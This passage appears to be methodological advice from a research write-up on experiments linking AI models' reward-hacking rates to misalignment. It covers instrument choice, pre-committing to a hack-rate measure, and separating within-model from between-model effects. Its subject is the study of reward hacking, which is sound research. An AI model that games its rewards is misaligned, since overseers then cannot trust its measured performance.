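- a plot with one point per run, showing its hack rate, misalignment, starting model and assigned setting.

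If the researchers plan to use the setting as an instrument, they should choose how to measure the hack rate before seeing the misalignment scores. Otherwise they could try the final rate, the cumulative share and the share of rewarded rollouts, then publish whichever gives the strongest result. They should also explain why the setting is unlikely to affect misalignment except through the hack rate, and give the range of hack rates that the ratio covers.

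A plot of misalignment against the realized hack rate is worth publishing even when no instrument is available, because it can reveal a possible threshold or an unusual run that the averages hide. But researchers should label its slope as an association and show the slope for each model separately. If misalignment rises with hacking across models but not among runs of the same model, differences between the models are a more likely explanation than the hacking itself.
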